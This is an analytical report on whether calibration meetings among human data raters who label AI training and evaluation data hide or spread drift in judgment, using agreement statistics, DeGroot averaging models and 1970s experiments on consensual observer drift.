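# Calibration meetings in data labeling: do they hide drift and spread shifts in judgment?

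## How calibration sessions work and what agreement measures

In a calibration session, people paid to label data or judge AI output compare their verdicts on the same items and settle how the written rules apply. Organisations hold these meetings to make verdicts consistent, because two careful people can read the same rule differently, and a model trained on their verdicts then learns from a mixture of both readings. But a group can agree on a mistaken reading as firmly as on a sound one. Its members' judgment may also change over months of work, through fatigue, practice or, more recently, contact with AI tools. A meeting may catch such a change, hide it, or spread it from a few people to the whole group.

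### Raters and the use of their verdicts

This report uses "rater" for anyone who does this work, including people called annotators, labelers or evaluators, and "rater pool" for everyone whose judgments are used for one task. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of contract workers who score Google's search results by a written manual at about 16,000. Google uses the scores to test and train its rankings. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

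*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI programme in which a contractor reads a real user's ChatGPT prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's responses.

Verdicts like these shape a model chiefly through reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, raters rank alternative outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. A second model, the reward model, then learns from the combined rankings to score any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Combining the rankings removes many errors that differ from rater to rater, because the majority outvotes them. It doesn't remove a leaning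 that most raters share, so the reward model learns that leaning too.

Raters' judgments are also used to test models. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, note that the "ground truth" behind machine-learning experiments usually comes from people, who often disagree. If raters' judgments shift, a model's measured quality can change even if the model stays the same.

### A session from start to finish

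Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) clearly describe one calibration session in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, a study at the software company Salesforce. They tested whether Google's Gemini models could stand in for human raters in scoring an automated customer-support agent's conversations. To get human scores for comparison, they contracted three raters who had never worked with the product. The raters were to score each recording from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including speech clarity and naturalness of delivery, using written descriptions of what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5.

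Each of the three raters first scored the same five practice recordings without seeing the others' scores. Such a score is a blind verdict, meaning that the rater records it before knowing what other people or an AI said about the item. It may be the only record of what the rater thought before the group discussion. The raters and a moderator then compared scores, discussed the disagreements one quality at a time, and agreed on how to read the written descriptions where they were ambiguous. They left the descriptions unchanged and kept the agreed readings as informal notes. The raters then scored 209 recordings, made up of 152 conversations and 57 clips that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by adding noise or dead air. Each rater received the recordings in a different random order. None of them knew which clips were damaged, and none ever saw Gemini's scores.

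The three raters still used the scale differently after the meeting. On speech clarity, one rater averaged 3.74 over the main batch and another 4.85. On audio clarity, the lowest and highest averages were 3.66 and 4.78. It is hard to tell whether the gaps would have been wider without the meeting, because the raters went straight from the discussion to the main batch without rating the practice recordings again. Nobody added the agreed interpretations to the written descriptions, so a fourth rater joining a month later would have had to rely on the old text and someone's notes.

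Other projects do record the outcome, in the guidelines or the answer key. For *FREA* (2026), a benchmark on whether proposed chemical reactions are feasible, two experts labelled 50 proposals under draft guidelines, discussed their disagreements by cause and amended the draft before the main work began. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) describes the same procedure as a loop of trial labelling, joint discussion and revision, repeated until disagreement falls to an acceptable level. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) notes that after a later revision, someone may have to review or discard the earlier labels, because they follow a rule that no longer holds.

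An answer key is a set of items with verdicts fixed in advance, which managers use to check raters. Many projects call these gold items. Calibration sessions can also supply verdicts for the key. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), a research team jointly labelled 100 messages between patients and care providers, in batches of 20 over several meetings, and refined its coding rules as it went. Two raters then worked independently, senior investigators led further meetings on the disagreements, and the team recorded each consensus as the gold standard. *FREA* includes 41 labels that its two experts settled in discussion, but rightly leaves them out of the agreement figures because the experts produced them jointly.

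Managers use gold labels both to admit raters and to monitor them afterwards. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutoring systems, raters labelled a pilot set alone, discussed their disagreements as a group, and could start the main task only if they reached at least 80% agreement with the gold labels. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a project on public comments about the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh, managers mixed gold items into the work at a rate of 2%. They paused and retrained any rater who fell below a threshold, and had affected batches relabelled where necessary.

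Some new rules come from outside calibration sessions. Engadget reported in *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* that Google told an outsourcing firm in December 2024 that its contractors should stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. An order like that may well change verdicts without changing how raters judge, so a record of who changed which rule, and when, matters as much as the verdicts.

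### One standard or each rater's own judgment

Convergence is the aim only when all raters are supposed to apply the same rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines, from descriptive labelling, in which the researcher wants to learn what different people believe. A company needs prescriptive labels to train a filter on its own content policy. But if a researcher wants to know how offensive different groups find a remark, letting the raters discuss it first would spoil the descriptive labels the study needs.

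Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by having 60 raters label 200 Twitter posts. Twenty raters said whether they personally found each post hateful, and agreed 73.9% of the time on average. Another twenty used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 93.7% of the time. The remaining twenty answered that same question with only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time, no more often than the first group. Detailed written rules can evidently raise agreement without a meeting, but merely telling people to apply a standard is not enough.

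Coyne draws the line in a similar place. If raters extend the developer's own preferences to new cases, or report on a matter of fact, agreement among them is a sensible check. If they serve as evidence of a population's views, or have a say because they represent that population, Coyne finds agreement measures "out of place". His two main examples come from early RLHF research. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning their model to their own preferences. They favoured rater candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit that same year, but also kept a chat channel for hard cases. Coyne objects that this channel diluted the raters' judgment with the researchers' own, though he accepts that it may have been necessary in practice.

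Much real work is a blend. One of the Project Lily guides that Cox saw describes an excellent response as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". To decide how warm is appropriate, a rater might consult company policy, public taste, or their own taste. A calibration session will produce an answer that the raters then apply consistently, but their consistency is no evidence that users share the preference.

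### Percentage agreement, kappa and accuracy

Agreement is how often raters give the same verdict on the same item, whether or not the verdict is right. Accuracy is how close verdicts come to a standard fixed independently of the raters. Researchers report agreement far more often than they report checks against known answers. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 mentioned human labelling or validation. An agreement figure appears in 156 of them, and control items with known answers in 28. (Some projects may have used such items and not said so.)

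The simplest measure is percentage agreement: the number of items with matching verdicts, divided by the number of items. Its weakness is luck. Two raters who both approve nearly everything will match on nearly everything, even if neither of them looks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains, by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each verdict:

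kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The correction for chance can be large. In the experiment on hateful posts, a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.78 when raters had detailed guidelines and 0.20 when they gave their personal opinion, a much wider gap than in the percentages.

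For example, two raters might check 100 items for a policy violation, with each flagging 50 and the two agreeing on 80. By chance, both would flag an item 0.5 × 0.5 of the time and both would pass it equally often, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Some months later, each flags 60 items and they still agree on 80. Chance agreement is now 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

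| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 40 | 50 |
| Only one flags (10 items each) | 20 | 20 |
| Neither flags | 40 | 30 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 52% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The flagging rate has risen by a fifth, but agreement has barely changed. A manager who tracked only kappa would see no reason to investigate.

Suppose the raters saw the same 100 items both times, and an independent panel would flag 50 of them: the 40 that both raters flagged at first, plus 10 of the 20 on which they split, five flagged by each rater. Each rater is then right on 90 items the first time and 80 the second, because both have started to flag ten items that the panel would pass. If the panel would instead flag those ten, each rater has improved from 80 right to 90. The agreement figures are the same in both cases, so only the panel's verdicts can show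 whether the raters now share a better understanding or an error.

Project reports do not always distinguish closer agreement from better labelling. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a project on French citizen consultations, four of the five raters met a third of the way through to discuss contributions that two of them had labelled very differently. The team says the meeting greatly improved quality, citing a fall from 0.10 to 0.08 in a measure of mismatch in how raters divided up the texts. This is a modest gain in agreement, some of which may be due to practice, and it does not show whether the later divisions were better. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, are more cautious about their own scores for chatbot advice. They concede that two people who wrote a scoring guide together will agree "almost by construction", so they had two outsiders score 191 of the responses.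 The outsiders' scores were close to their own (a weighted kappa of 0.82 on the main scale), which is good evidence that strangers can apply the guide, though not that the guide is right.

Low agreement also needs careful interpretation. In the Salesforce study, Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was between −0.15 and 0.08 for all eight qualities. Sayyad and colleagues attribute this to scores crowded at the top of the scale, which leave too little variation for the statistic to work with. That is plausible for the handling of accents, where the average score was 4.88 and all three raters were within a point of one another on 88.5% of recordings. It is a poor explanation for speech clarity, where the raters were that close on only 50.7% of recordings.

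An answer key measures accuracy only while it stays independent of the raters' judgments. If the raters' consensus becomes the key, a later check against it partly measures whether they still agree with their earlier judgments.

### Individual drift and shared drift

Klie and colleagues call a labelling process stable when raters treat similar items alike whether they see them early or late, and they use the term drift when raters do not. Tiredness and carelessness can cause drift, but so can revised guidelines or learning on the job, so it is not always for the worse. Individual drift is a gradual change in how one rater applies the guidelines. It tends to show up as growing disagreement with colleagues who have not changed. Shared drift is a change in the same direction across a group, as with the two raters who came to flag 60 items. Agreement within the group cannot reveal it. Experiments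 have looked for shared drift among observers who trained together.

If one rater in a pool of ten has grown stricter, a calibration session may bring that rater back to the guidelines, as intended, or it may move the other nine partway towards the stricter reading. Disagreement falls in either case, and an organisation that keeps only the agreed labels loses the sign that anyone's judgment had changed.

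The stricter reading might also have come from AI. OpenAI bans its contractors from using AI, and Cox found that several had lost their jobs for breaking the ban. This shows that some raters have used AI on the job, but not that it changed their judgment. If it did change the judgment of a few, and they argued persuasively for their reading at the next calibration session, that reading might end up in the guidelines or the answer key. Colleagues who had never consulted an AI would then apply it too. Do calibration sessions hide individual drift from the organisations that hold them, and can they spread a shift that AI caused in a few raters to the whole pool?

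## What a simple model of averaging predicts

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how groups come to agree by treating each person's judgment as a number. In each round, every member replaces their number with a weighted average of the group's numbers, including their own. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, credit an early version to the social psychologist French, who wanted to measure each member's power over a group's final view. Morris DeGroot, whose name the model usually carries, proposed it as a way for several experts to arrive at one shared probability estimate. For a group of n people, the rule is:

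new judgment of member i = w(i,1) × judgment of member 1 + … + w(i,n) × judgment of member n

The weights w are zero or positive, and each member's weights sum to 1. A member who puts all the weight on their own judgment never changes it.

A calibration session is roughly one such round. A rater's number could be how strictly they apply a rule, in points on a rating scale, where 0 is the strictness the guidelines intend. In the model, people move only because others differ from them, not because someone quotes the guidelines or gives a telling example. It can therefore show the effect of averaging alone, but not the effect of a good argument. The rater figures below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

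Averaging of this kind never widens a disagreement because, as Proskurnikov and Tempo explain, the highest judgment cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall from one round to the next. If everyone also keeps some weight on their own view, and at least one member influences all the others, directly or through intermediaries, the group converges on a single value, regardless of what the right answer is.

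### Independent errors

Averaging works best when people are wrong in unrelated ways. Suppose 20 raters scatter around the correct reading with a standard deviation of 1 point, some too strict and some too lenient. Their errors mostly cancel in the group mean, which typically misses by 1/√20, or about 0.22 points. If every rater moves 80% of the way to that mean, the typical individual error falls from 1 point to about 0.3. A rater who was exactly right will get slightly worse, but most will improve.

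The Overcoming Bias blog post *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* describes a real case in which only 6 of 2,231 players predicted better than the crowd. Players who could see nine other randomly chosen assessments should have ignored them only if they themselves were in the top 5%. Most of the benefit came from the first few extra assessments.

However, when all raters have equal weight, the meeting doesn't change the pool's mean, so an organisation that averages all 20 verdicts on every item would gain nothing from the discussion. The gain comes on items that only one or two raters see.

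Averaging works much better when members have equal weight. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved that repeated averaging brings a growing group to the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. Otherwise that member's error still affects the group's final view, however large the group grows. Influence need not come from skill. In an example that Proskurnikov and Tempo work through, three people stand in a line and each averages their own view with their neighbours'. The middle person has 3/7 of the influence on the final view and the others have 2/7 each, only because both of them listen to the middle person. A team lead who sits in on every site's calibration session may gain influence in the same way. In a shorter version of their paper, Golub and Jackson add that the speed at which a group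 converges is, in general, unrelated to its accuracy, so quick agreement is not a good sign.

### Three shifted raters in a pool of twenty

Now suppose that 17 of the 20 raters are at 0, but 3 have come to apply the rule 2 points too strictly. The mean is 6/20, or 0.30. In the session, everyone moves 80% of the way to the mean, which leaves the 3 shifted raters at 0.64 and the other 17 at 0.24.

The gap between the two groups has fallen from 2.0 points to 0.4, so the meeting would look successful. But the mean is still 0.30, because the error that three people had is now spread across all twenty.

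Whether this does harm depends on how the organisation uses the verdicts. If it relies on single raters, it may well be better off, since nobody is now badly wrong. If three randomly chosen raters vote on each item, voting usually filtered out the stricter reading before the meeting, because the chance that a panel included at least two of the three shifted raters was under 5%. After the meeting, every possible panel leans strict, so voting no longer filters that reading out.

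The mean doesn't change because everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it. If the three moved 80% of the way and the other 17 only 10%, the pool's mean would drop to 0.12, which is closer to the purpose of a calibration session. If the three instead had triple weight in the discussion, everyone would move towards 0.69 rather than 0.30. The 17 would end up at 0.55 and the three at 0.95, and the pool's mean would roughly double to 0.61. Experiments on discussion can test whether confident people carry extra weight.

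If the three had correctly noticed a kind of violation that their colleagues kept missing, the same figures would show a better judgment spreading through the pool, though in weaker form.

### Raters who return to the shifted reading

A single session moves the 17 by a quarter of a point. The outcome is much worse if the three come back to every session at +2, because whatever shifted them (a tool they use every day, say) keeps working on them between meetings. Each time, the 17 keep 20% of their own position and take 80% from a mean that includes three people at +2. Their position after each session is then:

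next position = 0.88 × current position + 0.24

They are at 0.24 after one session, 0.94 after five and 1.44 after ten, and approach 2. The majority eventually adopts the minority's reading in full.

This is a known mathematical effect of group members who never change their view. *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) shows that under DeGroot's rule, a single such member eventually draws a connected group of any finite size to its own value. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) makes explicit that several members with the same fixed view have the same effect. Their number and weight affect only how fast the group moves. With one returning rater instead of three, the rest of the pool would reach 0.67 after ten sessions, while three returning raters with triple weight would bring the others to 1.60 after five.

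The three may not seem stubborn, because they make concessions at every meeting and leave the first one at 0.64. A moderator would notice that they return to the same position only by comparing their blind verdicts from the start of successive sessions.

People who keep to the original standard reduce the drift. If one of the 17 never moved from 0, the other 16 would settle at 1.5 instead of 2. If three never moved, the rest would settle at 1.0, halfway between the two fixed groups.

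The slide all the way to 2 also depends on people closing even tiny gaps. Amir and colleagues propose a variant in which a person doesn't move if the average of the people they listen to is within some tolerance of their own position, and otherwise moves just far enough to bring it within that tolerance. They prove that, in large networks where each person hears from a limited number of others, this rule confines a fixed member's influence to its own neighbourhood. A meeting where all 20 hear one another is a different setting, but the rule still changes the result. If the 17 tolerated a gap of 0.3 points from the pool's mean, they would never leave 0. With a tolerance of 0.1, they would stop at 1.33.

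A pool can also drift without any fixed members. Amir and colleagues point out that if everyone perceives the others' views as even slightly higher than they are, opinions under DeGroot's rule rise without limit. Suppose that all 20 raters start at 0, but the moderator always records the agreed reading as 0.05 points stricter than it was, and everyone moves 80% of the way to the recorded value. The pool gains 0.04 points per session, or 0.4 after ten, even though the raters agree perfectly throughout.

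### A fixed answer key and a rewritten one

Besides listening to one another, raters reread the guidelines, and managers check their work against an answer key. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a fixed reference of this kind to DeGroot's model by making each new judgment partly the group's average and partly a fixed value. In the original theory this value is the person's own starting opinion, but Proskurnikov and Tempo allow it to come from outside. They also report that, unlike most models of opinion formation, this one has been validated in experiments with small and medium-sized groups.

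Suppose that between sessions the 17 move 20% of the way back to the original standard of 0, while the three still return to +2. The 17 then settle into a cycle, arriving at each session at about 0.65 and leaving it at 0.81. The answer key keeps them well short of 2 but doesn't undo the shift. A check just before any later session would also expose the problem, because it would find 17 raters leaning the same way by about two-thirds of a point.

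Both benefits disappear if managers rewrite the key after every session to match the reading that most raters left with. The 17 already match the new key, so nothing pulls them back. They follow the same path to 2 as before, and the check never detects an error. Moving the key only a tenth of the way to the new consensus each time slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

| Position of the 17 raters at the end of a session | 1st | 5th | 10th | Eventually |
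|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer key | 0.24 | 0.94 | 1.44 | 2 |
| Key fixed at the original standard | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Key moved a tenth of the way to each consensus | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Key rewritten to match each consensus | 0.24 | 0.94 | 1.44 | 2 |

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. They add to DeGroot's model an AI system that trains on the group's current beliefs and feeds a summary back to the members. The group is split into a majority and a minority, each of which listens mainly to its own side. The researchers look for ways of weighting the two sides in the training data that bring the final consensus closer to the average of everyone's initial information, across a range of assumptions about how separate the sides are and how much they rely on the AI. Such weightings exist if the system updates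 slowly enough. Above a certain speed there are practically none, because the system feeds the group's existing distortions back to it.

An answer key drawn from the raters' own consensus is a loop of the same kind, so Acemoglu and colleagues' result is a reason to revise the key slowly. The result doesn't carry over completely, because everybody in their model keeps updating, whereas the three raters at +2 always return to the same place, and even a slow key will eventually follow them. Slow revision does leave more time to notice the drift. After ten sessions, the key that moves by tenths is only at 0.50 while the other 17 raters are at 0.98, a difference that a check could still detect.

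### How many independent raters a pool is worth

Twenty matching verdicts are weaker evidence when the raters tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between the errors of two raters. If r is 0, 20 raters count as 20 independent ones. At r = 0.1 they count as about 6.9, and at r = 0.4 as about 2.3. Recruiting more people soon adds little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.4, even a hundred raters would count as less than 2.5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such upper limits tend to be "remarkably low".

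Correlations of this size do occur. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that ten human raters count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters on the same kind of task, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This probably understates the correlation among humans, because the standard was the majority view of the same 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made didn't count as an error.

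Calibration itself raises r, the correlation between any two raters' errors. In the favourable case above, where 20 raters begin with unrelated errors and move 80% of the way to their mean, r rises from 0 to 0.55 and the effective number of raters falls from 20 to 1.8. Each rater is typically far more accurate than before, but their agreement now provides little more evidence than the judgments of one or two of them would, because they have already used one another's judgments. An organisation that wants to count the raters as 20 independent opinions needs their blind verdicts from before the meeting.

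The formula assumes that every pair of raters is equally correlated. Kohli checked the result with a second method that doesn't need this assumption and got almost the same figure, 2.16 against 2.18, but a rater pool may be less uniform than that panel of models. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling e-commerce data, 21 AI judge configurations had an effective number of only about 2.6, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge in it.

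Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten AI judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They caution that the 3.5 figure doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. When shared errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even while majority decisions become less reliable.

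The three shifted raters are such a group. Suppose their errors match perfectly and no other errors in the pool are related. Only 3 of the 190 pairs of raters are then correlated, so r averages 0.016 and the pool is equivalent, by the formula, to about 15 independent raters. Most managers would find that figure reassuring, although at this stage they could still trace the shift to three people.

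## Experiments with observers who trained together

In the averaging model, people who meet move towards one another's judgments regardless of the written rule. In the early 1970s, psychologists began to suspect that their research assistants were doing much the same. Research on children's behaviour relied heavily on students who repeatedly watched a child for a few seconds and then marked which behaviours from a written list had occurred. If observers marked disruptive behaviour less often after a teacher tried a new way of reprimanding children, the researchers concluded that the new way worked.

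This conclusion is justified only if the observers apply the list, known as a code, in the same way throughout. To check this, researchers had two observers record the same child at the same time and calculated how often they agreed. But partners who compare notes for weeks may develop their own shared interpretation of the code, and they will then agree well even if both have moved away from the written definitions. Researchers call this consensual observer drift. *Guidelines for reporting research using Systematic Coding of Observed human Behaviour (SCOBe)* (Hillen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as coders adjusting their interpretations to agree more closely with other coders. Because the drift is shared, detecting it requires a comparison from outside the pair, such as an answer key or other observers who learned the same code.

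### Agreement within pairs and between pairs

In *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability* (Wildman, 1974), sixteen undergraduates new to the work learned a nine-category code for disruptive behaviour over seven one-hour sessions. The code was detailed but left room for judgment. Turning round in a chair counted only beyond 90 degrees, and leaving the chair to sharpen a pencil counted only after a minute and a half. But observers also had to decide whether a cough was deliberate, since automatic ones didn't count, and whether twiddling a pencil got in the way of learning.

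The students worked in pairs. A graduate student with 40 hours' experience with the code taught four of the pairs, who compared their ratings with hers and accepted her answers as the standard. The other four pairs watched the same videotapes but taught themselves. The graduate student sat in on their sessions but answered no questions about the code.

All sixteen then rated six more tapes of a nursery-school class. For part of each tape, Wildman compared each student's record with her partner's, and for the rest with that of someone from another pair trained in the same way. She announced only half of the comparisons beforehand. Her percentage agreement excluded stretches in which neither observer recorded anything, so a quiet class couldn't inflate it.

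Partners agreed 70% of the time, while members of different pairs agreed 62% of the time. Wildman had formed the pairs at random within each training group, so partners had no reason to be more alike at the start. Everyone had the same written code and tapes, and could discuss the categories with the whole training group. The extra agreement between partners therefore probably came from working together.

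Some of the agreement may have come from a shared reading of the code, and some from an effort to match when the students knew they were being checked. Agreement was 0.68 when they knew that Wildman was checking it and 0.64 when they didn't. Knowing about the check raised agreement more between partners than between students from different pairs, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

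The comparison of the two training methods matters most for calibration sessions. Average agreement was 0.66 in both groups, but the trainer-led students recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour than the self-taught students on the same tapes. The agreement scores alone would not have revealed this difference. If the trainer-led students had observed a class before a treatment and the self-taught students had observed it afterwards, the treatment would have seemed to calm the children even if it did nothing.

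Wildman had no answer key for these tapes, so it is unclear which group was more accurate. She favours the trainer-led group and advises observers to take their questions to one trainer rather than to each other, partly because that group's counts varied less (a variance of 0.039 against 0.068). This evidence is weak because the test treats the records of eight students as 96 independent values. The difference in the amount of behaviour recorded is more convincing. That test also seems to count each student more than once, but the difference is large enough that a stricter test would probably still find it. It is also unclear whether the training caused this difference, because Wildman assigned students to the two groups by when they were free, and a single trainer may simply have been strict.

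Wildman quotes a 1973 book chapter by the psychologists O'Leary and Kent, who had already reported a similar pattern. Observers within each group could agree well while the groups still differed significantly in what they recorded, by enough to distort the apparent effect of a treatment. These differences weren't stable, so a fixed correction, such as adding a tenth to the stricter group's counts, would not have solved the problem.

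Similar totals can also be misleading. *The Effect of Bias Instructions on the Judgments and Interobserver Agreements* (Wildman, 1977) describes a later experiment in which untrained observers judged slides of a posed girl. Wildman grouped the observers by how readily they marked a behaviour as present, then told some to be stricter and others to be more lenient. When the ready markers were told to be stricter and the reluctant markers to be more lenient, the two groups' totals became more alike, but they agreed on individual slides no more often than before. Lenient instructions also made observers less accurate, while strict ones had no effect on accuracy. A moderator who tells a harsh rater to be more lenient and a lenient rater to be stricter may therefore bring their flagging rates closer without making them agree more often on individual items.

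The gap between partners and other pairs also limits what agreement can prove about written guidelines. If a researcher publishes a code and cites the partners' 0.70 as evidence that its definitions are clear, part of that figure reflects what the partners worked out between themselves, which isn't in the document. Specialists in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, likewise argue that agreement coders reach by talking doesn't show that the written instructions in their codebooks work. To show that, people who have only the document need to reach the same verdicts. Ariel and Laban ran a test of this kind with two outside scorers.

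### Agreement with a partner and with an answer key

Wildman's thesis shows that groups can diverge while agreement stays level, but not whether anyone became less accurate. In *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, DeMaster, Reid and Twentyman (1977) tested this directly by having observers work in pairs and comparing their records with each other's and with an answer key. Some pairs learned how well they agreed with each other and with the key, some learned only how well they agreed with each other, and some received no feedback.

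| Feedback to the pair | Agreement with partner | Agreement with answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Partner and answer key | Rose | Rose |
| Partner only | Rose | Fell |
| None | Fell | Fell |

The partner-only pairs are the clearest experimental example of consensual drift. They got steadily better at agreeing while getting worse at applying the code. Under all three conditions, partners also agreed with each other significantly more than with members of other pairs, as in Wildman's experiment.

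Partner feedback may not have caused the loss of accuracy in this experiment, because the pairs without any feedback also lost accuracy. Observers may get worse when nobody tells them how they compare with a fixed standard. But when pairs had no feedback, their agreement fell too, which gave a supervisor some warning of the decline. Partner feedback hid the decline, because agreement rose as accuracy fell.

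In other cases, agreement and accuracy go together. Wolfe, Cone and Wolfe (1986), in *Social and solipsistic observer training*, trained four observers on videotapes of preschool children. Some of the training aimed for agreement between observers, and the rest aimed for each observer's consistency with their own earlier records. Neither approach generally produced high agreement with an answer key. During the training for agreement, the correlation between agreement and accuracy ranged from −0.16 to 0.89, so agreement could be anything from a useless stand-in for accuracy to an excellent one.

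Self-consistency was no more reliable as a sign of accuracy. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.23 to 0.99, so an observer who codes an old tape exactly as before may be repeating a mistake.

### Observers who know about the check

Other experiments of the period found a more abrupt change. In *Reliability assessment of observation data*, Reid (1970) told observers that he could no longer check their work, then secretly kept checking it. Every observer's accuracy dropped markedly. In *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, Taplin and Reid (1973) reported that the average drop was 25 percentage points and asked whether the prospect of further checks would prevent it.

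Taplin and Reid's eighteen observers, also students, coded a film of three mothers and their children. Each worked alone with an experimenter until she matched the answer key at least 70% of the time on two consecutive days. The observers then coded what they thought was new film that nobody else would code. Taplin and Reid told six that checking was over, and another six that someone would later check a random fifth of their sheets. The remaining six expected checks only on days announced in advance.

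Average agreement with the key fell from 81% on the last day of training to 65% on the first day of supposedly unchecked work. The three groups didn't differ significantly overall, so the threat of random checks didn't clearly prevent the decline. Observers who expected announced checks improved on those days and got worse again between them.

Reid and DeMaster (1972), in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, found the same pattern among students watching real preschool children. One pair agreed 82% of the time at the end of training. The next day, when they believed they were recording different children and that nobody could check them, they agreed 27% of the time. Their agreement never rose above 42% over the next nine days. Two other pairs, who expected announced checks, agreed 57% to 66% of the time on most unchecked days, and 76% and 72%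 of the time on the two days when they knew about the check.

Those four observers happened to attend a psychology lecture that described Reid's original deception. The teaching assistant noticed that they looked surprised. Their agreement that day was close to the training standard, but it had dropped again by the next day.

Taplin and Reid's observers had probably become less careful, rather than undergone consensual drift. A shared reading should develop gradually, through contact between observers, and wouldn't disappear on announced days. These observers worked alone, and their accuracy fell at once and then stayed roughly level. They also did worse on film segments that called for a wider variety of codes (a correlation of −0.52), as tired or hurried people might. This still matters for calibration sessions, because a rater who knows that colleagues are about to see her verdicts is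 working under an announced check. Her practice verdicts may show how well she can apply the guidelines, but not how well she applies them in ordinary work.

Observers can also change their reading of a rule to suit whoever is checking. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), by Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues, two assessors recorded disruptive behaviour alongside the observers. The assessors used different versions of the code and, according to Wildman's dissertation, deliberately scored four of the nine categories differently. When observers knew which assessor would check their work, they agreed more with that assessor than with the other. When they didn't know they were being checked, they agreed substantially less with both assessors and recorded less disruptive behaviour than either.

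These observers had at least three months of training and experience, so the result can't be explained by novices learning the code. They seem to have learned each assessor's interpretation and used it when that person was checking. A calibration session could produce similarly temporary agreement, with raters adopting the moderator's interpretation for an hour and then returning to their own, like the three shifted raters in the averaging model.

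The result may also explain an odd finding in Taplin and Reid's experiment. A professor and two graduate students each trained six of the observers, and the professor's trainees agreed least with the answer key. Taplin and Reid suggest that the professor, who had led the earlier research on drift, somehow conveyed that he expected them to get worse. But the two graduate students had written the key. They coded each segment separately, then replayed it and discussed their differences until they agreed. If these discussions led them to interpret the codes in their own way, only their trainees would have learned that interpretation. The lower scores would then partly reflect a difference between teachers rather than a loss of accuracy.

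### The remedies that researchers proposed

Kazdin (1977), in *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment*, reviewed what can distort agreement figures, including drift, observers knowing they are being checked, complicated codes, and observers' expectations and feedback. A website for behaviour analysts sums up the advice as checking for drift every few sessions, keeping codes short and clear, hiding the study's purpose from observers, and retraining them after long breaks. Shorter codes would probably reduce carelessness, since Taplin and Reid's observers did worst on the most varied material. Hiding a study's purpose helps when observers might see what the researcher hopes they will see, which is less of a concern when raters don't know which model produced an answer.

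Neither measure prevents two partners from developing an interpretation of the definitions that only they share. Retraining might prevent this if the trainer goes back to the original definitions, but retraining by the same group can reinforce the interpretation it has already reached.

Taplin and Reid suggested training observers well beyond the required standard, so that they would still meet it after the usual drop. This makes sense when observers suddenly become less careful, because that decline levels off, but it helps less when their interpretation keeps changing.

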